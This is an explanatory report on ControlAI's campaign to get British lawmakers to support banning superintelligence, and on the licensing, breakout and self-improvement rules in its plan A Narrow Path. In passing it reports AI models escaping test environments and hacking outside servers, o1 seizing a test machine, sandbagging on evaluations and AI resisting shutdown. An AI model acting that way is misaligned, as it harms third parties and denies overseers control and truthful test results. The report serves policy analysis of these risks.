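# ControlAI's parliamentary campaign and its plan to prevent superintelligence

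## What is ControlAI, and where did it come from?

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group in London that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that would surpass humans across most tasks and could escape their control. Andrea Miotti founded the group in October 2023 and is its chief executive. Its main work is asking lawmakers for meetings, explaining why its staff believe superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and requesting a public declaration of support. ControlAI reports on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 lawmakers in the UK and 30 in Canada support the campaign.

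ControlAI has a team of fewer than 15, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, which Miotti posted in March 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the team at 9 to 15 full-time employees over 2025 and early 2026, of whom about three dealt directly with UK parliamentarians. Of the 125 British supporters as of 5 May 2026, the assessment counts 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI also claims more than 200,000 readers for its weekly newsletter.

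The text that those lawmakers support is milder than ControlAI's own demand. Signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* affirm that scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, that specialised AI in fields such as medicine brings benefits, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The text does not commit them to a ban on superintelligence, whereas ControlAI wants a worldwide one. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, treats an international prohibition as the only adequate goal and warns against half-measures. Miotti (2026) made the same demand in TIME on 23 September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent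 AI While We Still Can*.

The count of 125 measures support for regulation, not prohibition. The closest figure for prohibition is from September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

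### Superintelligence and the case for alarm

No company has built a superintelligence, and ControlAI defines the word in more than one way. Its home page describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and elsewhere it writes of systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. An amendment that one of its supporters submitted to a cybersecurity bill in early 2026 instead describes a system that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The first two definitions set a very high bar and give a regulator little to test. A system could plausibly meet the third, by breaking into defence networks and evading its operators, while being far less intelligent than humanity combined.

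The argument for extinction risk starts from how companies make these systems. Engineers train a very large network on data, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then find out what it can do. They understand little of the computation inside. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) point out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that some abilities of existing models came to light only after millions of people were using them. Many researchers also expect a capable enough system to resist being shut down or having its aims changed, whatever those aims are, because a machine that is switched off cannot finish its task. Operators can usually overcome such resistance today, but they might not be able to if the system were better than they are at science, business, politics and manipulation. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who is now ControlAI's US director, argued around the time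 of the 2023 AI summit that the future would belong to such systems if people built them without controlling them.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds signed it, including Nobel laureates and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, cites a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, that without precautions, loss of control to rogue systems could come in "as little as a few years". ControlAI now says on its website that superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

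The computer scientist Yann LeCun disputes the step about resisting shutdown, arguing that superintelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves. Others accept the danger but expect engineers to find a safe way to build such systems. Miotti and colleagues concede this last point in a footnote, but claim that none of the proposed safe methods has broad expert agreement behind it, whereas everyone can agree that a superintelligence nobody builds will not kill anyone. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than a lawmaker might take from a briefing. Three of the best-known signatories of the 2023 statement run companies that went on building more powerful models. Their signatures are good evidence that serious people think the risk is real, but not that those people want a prohibition.

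### From Conjecture to ControlAI

The people behind ControlAI built AI before they entered politics. In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that aimed to replicate GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, and release the results for free. Two years later, Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. *Conjecture* (2022), a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the company as for-profit. The company's investors included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy and Sam Bankman-Fried.

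Conjecture's leaders moved towards policy during 2023. In March, Leahy signed the open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an otherwise sceptical review of the company, notes that he was doing a lot of outreach to UK policymakers. In September he spoke to the House of Lords about extinction risk. On 13 October Conjecture posted the paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis on its website. The paper proposes a treaty under which one international laboratory would hold a monopoly on advanced AI research.

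Miotti was on Conjecture's staff in this period. The best available source for the job title, Head of Strategy and Governance, is a weak one, a draft Wikipedia article that was still awaiting review in April 2026. The October paper at least places Miotti's policy work at Conjecture in the month ControlAI launched. It also takes a softer position than the present one. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that their aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", and they would have let the single laboratory build more capable systems once it had proved the earlier ones safe.

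### The early campaigns

ControlAI launched for the AI Safety Summit, which then prime minister Rishi Sunak convened at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. It wanted to stop the governments there from endorsing responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise certain tests and safeguards as their models grow more powerful. The companies presented these policies as a restraint on AI development, but ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that they left the companies free to scale up without outside limits.

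ControlAI dates this campaign to November and December 2023, but it was under way earlier. Before the summit, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another pressure group with a small billboard campaign, told its readers that ControlAI was "doing bigger campaigning in London". It also reported a poll by ControlAI and YouGov in which 74% of respondents thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities, and 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

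ControlAI lists among its achievements that it made AI a front-page subject for British journalists, that Sunak declined to use the term "responsible scaling" when asked, that the summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies, and that the prime minister gave a speech recognising AI as a major extinction risk. These things may all have happened without ControlAI causing them. The heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement using the word "extinction" five months earlier, and a prime minister hosting a summit on AI safety had little need for a group a few weeks old to raise the subject. The communiqué is the more interesting case, because ControlAI had a specific aim and the outcome matched it. But showing that the campaign changed anything would require an earlier draft containing an endorsement, or the word of an official who took part.

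ControlAI next campaigned, from December 2023 to June 2024, for governments to legislate against deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio and video that imitate real people. The campaign is an awkward fit for a group whose staff now consider it a failure to spend time on any AI risk other than extinction. Miotti and colleagues describe the campaign as sincere and say they remain proud of it. They say they ran three campaigns in quick succession up to mid-2024, then refined their thinking, and have worked exclusively on extinction risk since the end of 2024. Leahy linked the two causes at the time, and TIME ran a piece on his views headlined "Researcher: To Stop AI Killing Us, First Regulate Deepfakes".

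Some people who share the group's fears still trust it less because of the episode. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place, a critic accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and of "strategic conflation" in how they talk about existential risk. Miotti replied with a dated list of occasions on which they had spoken publicly about extinction, starting with Leahy's appearance in the Lords. The list is a strong defence of their record since late 2024, but it has no entries between October 2023 and October 2024, the period that includes the deepfakes campaign. A critic would ask about those months, but the gap proves little by itself because Miotti offered the list only as a few examples.

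In October 2024, Miotti, Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that AI threatens human survival. The same month, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, its plan for preventing superintelligence. ControlAI says it began systematically briefing UK lawmakers the next month. It calls this method the Direct Institutional Plan, which its list of campaigns dates from March 2025, though staff had already been holding meetings for some months. It began work on the US Congress in mid-2025.

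### Is it a spin-off?

ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a private company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) organisation in the US. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, only members who each promise to pay a small sum if it fails, so neither Conjecture nor its investors could hold equity in ControlAI. People sometimes call ControlAI a spin-off of Conjecture, but it is not one in the usual business sense, where a parent company separates part of itself and keeps a stake in the result, sells it or gives it to shareholders. A 501(c)(4) is a type of non-profit that may lobby without the limits that apply to charities. ControlAI is not a registered charity in Britain either, where the law denies that status to bodies whose purpose is to change legislation. As a result, donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax.

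ControlAI and Conjecture are closely linked in staff and ideas, and staff have moved only from Conjecture to ControlAI. Miotti came from Conjecture. Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture, co-wrote ControlAI's case for a $50 million budget. Shimi, a policy researcher at ControlAI, ran Conjecture's incubator for new researchers in 2022. Leahy advised ControlAI while running Conjecture, announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was closing, and joined ControlAI to lead its American work from Washington. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* gives his title as US Executive Director.

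It is less clear whether Conjecture helped fund ControlAI at the start. A company can support a non-profit's first months without owning it, through a grant, free office space or staff on loan, and ControlAI does not address this in its description of itself. Such support, or a shared board, would most likely appear in the accounts and lists of directors that British companies must file at Companies House, the public register. On the available evidence, "spin-off" is wrong about ControlAI's ownership and fair about its people, but unproven about its funding.

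### What a British legislator can do

ControlAI calls all its British supporters lawmakers, but their powers differ greatly. The House of Commons has 650 elected members, the MPs, and a government stays in office only while it has their confidence. Most members of the House of Lords, the peers, are appointed for life. Peers revise bills and can delay most of them for about a year, but the Commons can then override them. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures make law for their own nations on matters such as health and education. Rules for AI companies across the whole UK would have to come from the UK Parliament, so the 32 devolved signatories can support the campaign publicly but cannot vote on such a law.

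A second division, between ministers and backbenchers, matters as much. Ministers are the MPs and peers who form the government, and they must defend its policy in public or resign. Backbenchers hold no post in the government or in the opposition's leadership team, and can sign what they like. A campaign will therefore get most of its signatures from people who do not decide what the government does. The 93 Westminster signatories are split almost equally between MPs and peers, so about 46 or 47 are MPs, roughly 7% of the Commons.

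One of backbenchers' three main tools is the private member's bill, which becomes law in the same way as a government bill, by passing every stage in both Houses and receiving royal assent. Very few become law, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Private members' bills compete for a handful of Fridays in each session, and opponents can block one by talking until time runs out. MPs whose names come up in an annual ballot get first call on those Fridays. Other MPs can use the Ten Minute Rule, which allows one speech of up to ten minutes for a new bill, at a busy time of the parliamentary day, and one of the same length against it. If the House agrees, the MP may introduce the bill, which then joins the back of the queue. Ministers often let this happen without a vote because they lose nothing by it, so the House's agreement at that point is little evidence of support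 for the bill's contents.

An amendment is a proposed change to a bill going through Parliament. It can add a new clause, which is why many amendments have numbers beginning with NC. An amendment is often the better way to change the law, because the government wants the main bill to pass and has set aside time for it. But it must fit the subject of the bill, and a government with a majority can vote it down. Backbenchers often expect to lose and propose one anyway, to make a minister explain the government's position or to win a concession at a later stage.

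Backbenchers can also secure a debate in either House. A minister has to reply on the official record, but these debates don't change the law, even if they end in a vote.

### Labour's promise

The campaign statement refers to a promise in the Labour Party's manifesto for the July 2024 general election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won a large majority. The King's Speech on 17 July, in which the monarch read out the new government's programme, repeated the commitment in looser words, saying that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but the programme did not include an AI bill.

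ControlAI's drafting makes good use of Labour's manifesto promise to regulate a few AI companies. A Labour backbencher who signs the statement is asking the government to keep its promise, which is much easier than rebelling, and members of other parties can sign to embarrass the government. But the manifesto did not mention superintelligence, and a government could honour it in full by making safety tests mandatory while the companies kept working towards superintelligence. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that by October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

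## How would A Narrow Path stop a country from building superintelligence?

Labour's manifesto left open what binding rules on AI should contain. ControlAI has had a detailed answer since October 2024. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) proposes measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years and to leave the world stable. (Miotti's co-authors used their forum names when the three announced the plan on 7 October on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.) The plan assumes that the risk of extinction is real and is written for readers who agree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand will find the measures far out of proportion to the risk.

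A Narrow Path has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately create new laws and institutions. Phase 1 is about keeping rival states to an agreement, and Phase 2 is about building powerful AI that people can control.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, dated 25 October 2024, Miotti called the 20-year figure a "forcing function". It made him and his co-authors check whether their measures, taken together, would hold for that long, rather than settle for measures that might help a little. They chose 20 years because governments are slow, international agreements take years, and the science needed to control such systems barely exists. Without intervention, they expected superintelligence in three to 15 years. The figure is therefore a design target, not an estimate of when the science will be ready. The podcast's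 host suggested that the underlying principle was to wait for as long as the problem takes to solve, which fits the argument better but gives legislators no fixed period to plan for.

In Phase 0, A Narrow Path sets four safety conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs able to break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps AI below superhuman level. It proposes six policies to enforce them. Three ban superintelligence, AIs that improve other AIs, and AIs that can break out. The others are a duty to justify a system's safety before deploying it, a licensing system, and a treaty in which states accept the same limits.

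ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* says the group's lobbying method applies the plan's principles. For its lobbying, ControlAI condensed the plan's domestic rules into a brief of a few pages, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which has British, American and general versions. The British version would turn the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies advanced AI, into a regulator with legal powers. The briefs' wording differs from the plan's in places, and some of the differences are important.

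### AIs that improve AIs

The other limits depend on preventing AI systems from doing AI research. If a country caps the computing power a company may use to train a model, researchers will keep finding more efficient methods, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. While people do that research, a regulator has time to notice and tighten the cap. If AI systems did it at machine speed, the cap could become ineffective before anyone revised it. Miotti therefore treats preventing this as necessary for any safety regime.

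A Narrow Path coins the term "found systems" for AIs that developers produce by mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. The term covers ChatGPT but excludes ordinary software, such as a payroll program, which the policy is not meant to ban. The policy forbids found systems from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". According to Miotti, GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5 would be a clear breach. A language model that trained itself by adjusting its own parameters would also break the rule.

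The rule would still allow a good deal. Engineers could use AI to transcribe a meeting about their next model, fix typos with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and have AI write trivial functions. Handwritten programs could optimise other handwritten programs. Miotti said the rule would not cover Nvidia's use of AI to design chips either. Companies would need internal protocols against self-improvement and would have to teach their staff why it is dangerous. Courts would decide borderline cases.

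Those cases include much of programmers' daily work. When the host asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses a language model to write code for the company's next system, Miotti replied that such help lies on a spectrum and becomes more dangerous as people delegate more of the work. In *Critique of The Narrow Path*, starship006 (2024) called this condition extreme, but considered the conditions on breakout and unbounded AIs reasonable and the limit on general intelligence potentially so. Many programmers have an assistant draft a function, which they then edit. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its help becomes "major". An engineer might consider a program that searches for the best training settings trivial, while a regulator might consider it AI research. The critic expected any boundary to be either far too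 strict to implement or far too weak to be useful.

In the same critique, starship006 questioned how much the rule would help. One danger it addresses is an accidental explosion in capabilities, which many researchers doubt will happen. Another is that a malicious group could use AI to build a dangerous system sooner, but starship006 thought other measures would deal with that better. The blogger preferred a less demanding plan based on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if the AI tried to get round them. The blogger described this overall view as "semi-weakly held".

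The reply from A Narrow Path asked whether the condition still seemed too onerous after a reading of the policy that enforces it, which uses a narrower definition. This answers only part of the objection. The definition limits the ban to found systems, which spares a great deal of harmless software. But Copilot is itself a found system, so the definition does not help an engineer who wants to know how much Copilot may write. ControlAI's British brief makes the problem worse by dropping the limits that the reply relies on. It states that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", "particularly" those that people did not write directly. It omits the words "major role", and "particularly" extends the ban to handwritten software that the plan had exempted.

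AI companies have since moved well past the disputed boundary. Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their current models to speed up the engineers who built the next ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a "quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026", and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A company could still argue that people choose the experiments and the AI only writes the code. That argument would be hard to sustain if the AI wrote most of the training software, because *A Narrow Path* was meant to stop GPT-4 from giving "considerable" help with GPT-5.

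This change weakens the objection that the rule is vague, because a regulator does not need a precise boundary to see that the leading companies would be breaking it. But it strengthens the objection that the rule is too burdensome. In 2024 the rule would have denied companies a convenience, whereas today it would make them reorganise how they do research. ControlAI can answer that the feedback loop it wanted to keep slow has since sped up, which is a reason to act sooner. Whether that justifies the burden depends mostly on how likely one thinks an intelligence explosion is, and both sides disagreed about that from the start.

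The exemption for chips also looks weaker. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes tests in 2026 of how well AI models could optimise software for Ascend chips, a Chinese line of AI processors. He treats this skill as part of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. If an AI makes training software run faster, its developer can train a better model on the same chips. A faster chip design also lets the developer train a better model, so a ban that covered software but not hardware would leave that route open.

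### AIs that can break out

A Narrow Path would prohibit AI systems capable of getting out of the environment they are confined to, which might be a physical machine, a sealed-off test server or a company's internal network. Miotti compares such a system to a prisoner who can open the cell door, because a limit on what an AI may do is useless if the AI can leave the environment where the limit applies.

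Developers would carry the burden of proof. They would have to show that they are not deliberately building AI that can escape its environment, design that environment to prevent escape, and remove or constrain the ability if they find it. If they cannot, Miotti said, the system "shouldn't be around". Outside inspectors would judge disputed cases. A company could still give its AI access to the internet or to a customer's email, but under the British brief the regulator could forbid even authorised access if it considered that access too extensive to be safe.

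Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. The testers had given o1 a broken hacking exercise that could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of the virtual machine hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the environment and found the solution there. It crossed one boundary but did not leave the server. Miotti admitted that people disagree about whether this counts as a breakout, and said this was a reason to have outsiders decide.

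The law would need to specify which boundary inspectors should enforce. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) examines all six policies for weaknesses, starting with vague definitions, and finds that the policies on AI capabilities lack technical soundness. It was one person's entry in a short research contest run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, so it carries less weight than a full legal or technical review. But the wording of ControlAI's own brief supports the complaint about definitions. The British version says that AI systems "must not escape", while the general version says that they "must not be able to escape". Under the first wording, a developer breaks the law when a system escapes. The second would make a system illegal if it were able to escape, even if it had never tried. That is closer to the plan, but a violation would be much harder to prove.

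Events in 2026 show why the choice matters. Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information that would help them pass the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that six of them, involving three Claude models, had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

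In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera urges scepticism about the story of models "going rogue". The incidents did happen during hacking tests, where testers want a model to look for weaknesses. But the condition does not depend on motive. Models from both companies got out, so both companies would have been in breach under either wording. The "able to" version also requires companies to show beforehand that this will not happen, and a failure that occurs once in tens of thousands of runs is very easy to miss in advance.

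### Unbounded AIs

A Narrow Path calls an AI unbounded if its developer cannot establish in advance what it will and will not be able to do. An engineer can calculate how many lorries a bridge will carry before it is built, but AI developers learn what a model can do only after training it.

Under the policy, developers would make a safety case to the regulator. World Economic Forum (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of this engineering term: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The case would only have to cover "capabilities of concern", such as helping someone to build a biological weapon or revealing classified nuclear information. Developers could choose their own method of proof.

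Specialised systems would pass easily. Miotti's first example was a neural network that looks for cancer in medical images. It is trained only on such images, can only output text and cannot run code, so its developer can be confident that it will not hack anything. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, is far more powerful but is also limited to one subject. A general chatbot might qualify if its developer could guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not learned any indirectly from the rest. Better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might provide another way to qualify.

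The plan has an unresolved difficulty. Miotti believes a general system can be bounded but conceded that nobody had done it. The British brief nonetheless forbids companies to develop or deploy any AI without a robust safety case, even models too small to need a licence. Read literally, that outlaws the general-purpose chatbots that ControlAI says it does not want to ban. In the same podcast, Miotti agreed with the host that the organisation opposes superintelligence and not AI development as a whole, and he expected AI to transform work and education during the 20 years.

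A regulator could avoid that result by accepting less, such as a set of passed tests and a promise to monitor the model in use. The chatbots would then stay on the market, but the condition would no longer serve its purpose of providing knowledge in advance. How demanding the condition is depends on the meaning of "robust", which the brief doesn't define.

ControlAI's drafting adds to the uncertainty. The general version describes a safety case as an argument for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". A developer could meet that test with a model that is able to give instructions for making a pathogen but reliably doesn't. The same model would fail under Miotti's account, in which the developer must show that the model *cannot* give them. The American version, which was written for legislators, says companies should not develop or deploy AI systems "unless a robust safety case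 cannot be made", an obvious slip that reverses the rule.

### Limiting general intelligence

Only the last condition bears directly on superintelligence. Ideally, A Narrow Path would forbid any AI above a set level of intelligence, with a safety margin below the point at which an AI could overpower humanity. It can't set that level because nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a common scale for people and machines. Miotti compares the situation to the study of heat before thermometers.

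The plan uses computing power as a proxy for a model's capability, since more computing power in training generally produces a more capable model. Computing power is also easier to police than ideas, because it requires expensive chips housed in large buildings. The approach goes back to *Taking control*, which recommended a global cap on the computing power used in training.

Miotti acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure. In 2022 DeepMind researchers worked out a better balance between model size and training data, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, and models improved greatly for the same compute. The o1 model gained much of its ability by doing more computation while answering a question, which a training threshold does not cover. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued more broadly that rules tied to training compute may quickly go out of date. Developers increasingly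 combine several models with other software, so the capabilities and risks of the finished product come from more than its central model.

A Narrow Path also proposes a second trigger. Governments would give AI systems the same tasks as remote workers, people who do their jobs entirely through a computer, and compare the results. A system that outperformed the workers would be treated as if it had crossed the compute threshold, however little computing went into it. The comparison is with human workers because of the concern that AI could improve itself. People can do AI research, so an AI with a person's general competence could do it too, and faster. AlphaFold would remain legal even though it outperforms every human at its one task, because the limit applies to general ability.

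This is a better idea than the compute threshold, but it is less developed. It leaves open which workers an AI would be compared with, and in which jobs. An AI might outperform the average bookkeeper but not the average lawyer. The reviewer of Giftson's entry singled out another problem it raises, sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does badly in a test. A company that stood to lose its licence would also have little reason to get the best performance out of its model. The British brief mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" without describing any, so for now the numbers a legislator could put into a law are the ones for compute.

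### The licences

Those numbers count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a data centre in FLOP per second. ControlAI's brief sets out three licences.

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | Above 10^25 FLOP in training | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down |
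| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | Above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None given | Changes to the model must comply with safety rules; approval is automatic if they add no significant capability |

Together, the first two thresholds would slow down a developer who tried to avoid the regulator. A data centre running at exactly 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to train a model that required a licence. In practice it would take longer, because chips never run at full speed for that long. The developer could instead link several small sites, but the chips would have to constantly exchange data between them, which slows training.

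The plan would also cap the total capacity of each data centre, at what Miotti called a pretty high limit. The cap is meant to secure "breakout time", nuclear inspectors' term for the period between a decision to cheat and the finished weapon. If the regulator knows how fast the largest permitted centre can work, it can calculate how long an illegal training run would take there.

The compute licence would apply to far more than the giant companies. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second in training, so around a hundred of them would reach the threshold. Many universities and medium-sized firms have that many.

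Keep the Future Human, an essay with a rival proposal, gives as an example a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training an AI and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training limit is a hundred times ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it is a hard cap, whereas ControlAI's threshold is the point at which companies would have to start asking permission.

### A developer applies

Suppose a British company wants to train a chatbot with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed by multiplying the two figures together and then by six, which gives about 10^26 FLOP. This is ten times the threshold. It is also the size of the largest training runs at the time of Belfield (2025), according to that paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

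The company applies to AISI for a training licence before it begins, and submits its plans for managing the risks. These must match the promises that leading AI companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to restrict development if the dangers became unacceptable, and must explain how the company would shut the model down. To finish training in 100 days, the company needs a data centre that can sustain about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, more than a hundred times the level at which the operator needs a compute licence. The operator must know who the company is and keep track of the chips, so AISI can check the company's account of the training run against the operator's records.

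The company must also comply with the four prohibitions, which would be difficult. If its engineers wrote most of the training software with last year's model, they may have broken the rule on AIs improving AIs before the run starts. The company needs a safety case for a general chatbot, and no developer had managed to make one when Miotti described the rule. It must also show that the model will stay in its environment and will not surpass people at general tasks, but it can learn what the model can do only by training it. The brief calls for checks before, during and after development, so AISI could grant the licence in stages, but the brief sets no standard for passing any of the checks.

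Suppose the company succeeds anyway, and a hospital supplier wants the chatbot to draft letters to patients. The supplier needs an application licence, which it gets automatically because drafting letters adds no significant capability. If it retrained the model to run laboratory equipment, it would have to justify that use separately. The American version would also require the supplier to declare the purpose and the sector, to prevent anyone from getting approval for a harmless use and then selling the system for a dangerous one.

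An AI Security Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order a model or application to be shut down. The general version of the brief adds that the regulator could punish developers who break the prohibitions by withdrawing their licences, deleting their AI systems and pursuing criminal charges.

ControlAI's choice of regulator is contentious. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that AISI become independent but remain a technical body, which would develop the science of testing AI and support outside assessments without regulating anyone. Companies may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them, but ControlAI's plan requires a regulator with the power to stop a training run, which a purely technical body would lack.

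Other critics object to licensing itself. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that lobbying for it can be seen as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. That charge fits ControlAI poorly, since its rules would hurt the largest companies most. But the American brief suggests paying for the regulator with fees from the companies it regulates, which would give the regulator a financial interest in their survival. Lawfare is more favourable, saying that licensing may work if the details are right, but warns that excessive burdens could lock in the dominance of a few powerful firms. Giftson likewise found a lack of equity in the licensing framework. The low compute threshold is the most likely cause of such an effect, because a university with a hundred chips would need to track its hardware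 and vet its users much as Microsoft does.

Open models are harder to deal with. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* points out that governments can license radio frequencies because they are scarce, whereas anyone can download a capable AI model for free. A training licence would catch the next large model before its developer released it, but it would not recall the copies of earlier models that people already have. The prohibitions that apply to small models would also be almost impossible to enforce against someone running one at home. This matters less for preventing superintelligence, which would probably need far more computing power than a home user has. That holds only as long as training methods do not improve too much, which is why *A Narrow Path* puts so much weight on stopping AIs from improving AIs.

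Giftson proposed starting oversight earlier, when factories make the silicon chips, and halting the development of general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. Even then, Giftson thought, the policies would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. One reason is that the imaginary company could train its chatbot in Texas, beyond AISI's reach, and the British brief has no licence for a model imported after training.

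## How would the plan hold between countries, and what comes after?

A British ban would stop companies from building superintelligence in Britain, but a system built in Texas or Shanghai would endanger people in Britain just as much. A country that stopped alone would give up part of its AI industry and still face the risk. The ban would also be hard to keep. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti described a government that has limited its AI companies, sees other countries rushing ahead and asks why it is holding itself back. He expected this pressure to build until governments got round their own safety rules.

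National bans could still be a first step. Hausenloy and colleagues thought the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most of the development of advanced AI, could impose national moratoriums and later turn them into a treaty. Britain could join such a group but could not substitute for the United States.

### Two international bodies

Stability, Phase 1 of A Narrow Path, would set up international institutions. Miotti and colleagues want these to withstand rivalry between states and to stop rogue governments or private groups from building dangerous AI. Miotti described two such institutions in the podcast.

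The International AI Safety Commission would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member had a licensing system and enforced the plan's four safety conditions. Members could also monitor each other. Miotti thinks the nuclear model fits because AI depends on advanced chips, which inspectors can count just as they count the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. He also pointed out that a warhead does nothing until someone uses it, whereas AI agents act on their own and can behave like an adversary. If he is right, no state could keep a superintelligence in reserve as a deterrent.

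The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Its scientists would do research too advanced for private companies, under the kind of security states use for defence secrets. Once they had shown a result to be safe, GUARD would share it with the countries in the agreement. This would give governments a reason to join and less reason to start their own projects.

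The plan's executive summary does not cover who would run these bodies, how they would vote or what penalties they could impose. Miotti said that members should sanction countries that broke the rules, but he offered no scale of penalties. He gave more detail on detection, saying that large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, and that inspectors can visit them. The plan's cap on the size of each centre would give inspectors time to react if a country began to cheat. Bengio and others are working on chips that could later help by confirming that a training run has a valid licence and measuring how much computing it uses. Miotti said this would give inspectors a clearer view than they have of nuclear programmes, but he wanted governments to agree on the policy without waiting for the technology.

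### What would keep states in

Miotti's first answer is self-interest, since a leader who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to race for it. Not every leader believes this, so the plan also offers countries that join a share in GUARD's discoveries. The podcast's host asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on that share, since a discovery useful in medicine might also help someone make a weapon. Miotti accepted the problem. A more powerful version of AlphaFold could help people design new pathogens, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments and others not at all. Countries would therefore be least sure of receiving the most powerful technology, which is what a government tempted to act alone would want most.

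The agreement would also restrict the spread of dangerous models, including those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. Miotti argued that this would protect privacy, because if everyone had a technology as dangerous as a nuclear weapon at home, only far more intrusive surveillance could keep the world safe.

His last argument is that the alternative to cooperation is war, because one country would have to force the others to stop, and some of the others have nuclear weapons. He cited the IAEA, the convention against biological weapons and the widespread ban on human cloning as precedents for cooperation. The last two are weaker precedents than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to find it. No state stood to gain a decisive advantage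 over its rivals from human cloning. Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel, and international controls have slowed their spread without stopping it.

### Measuring intelligence and proving safety

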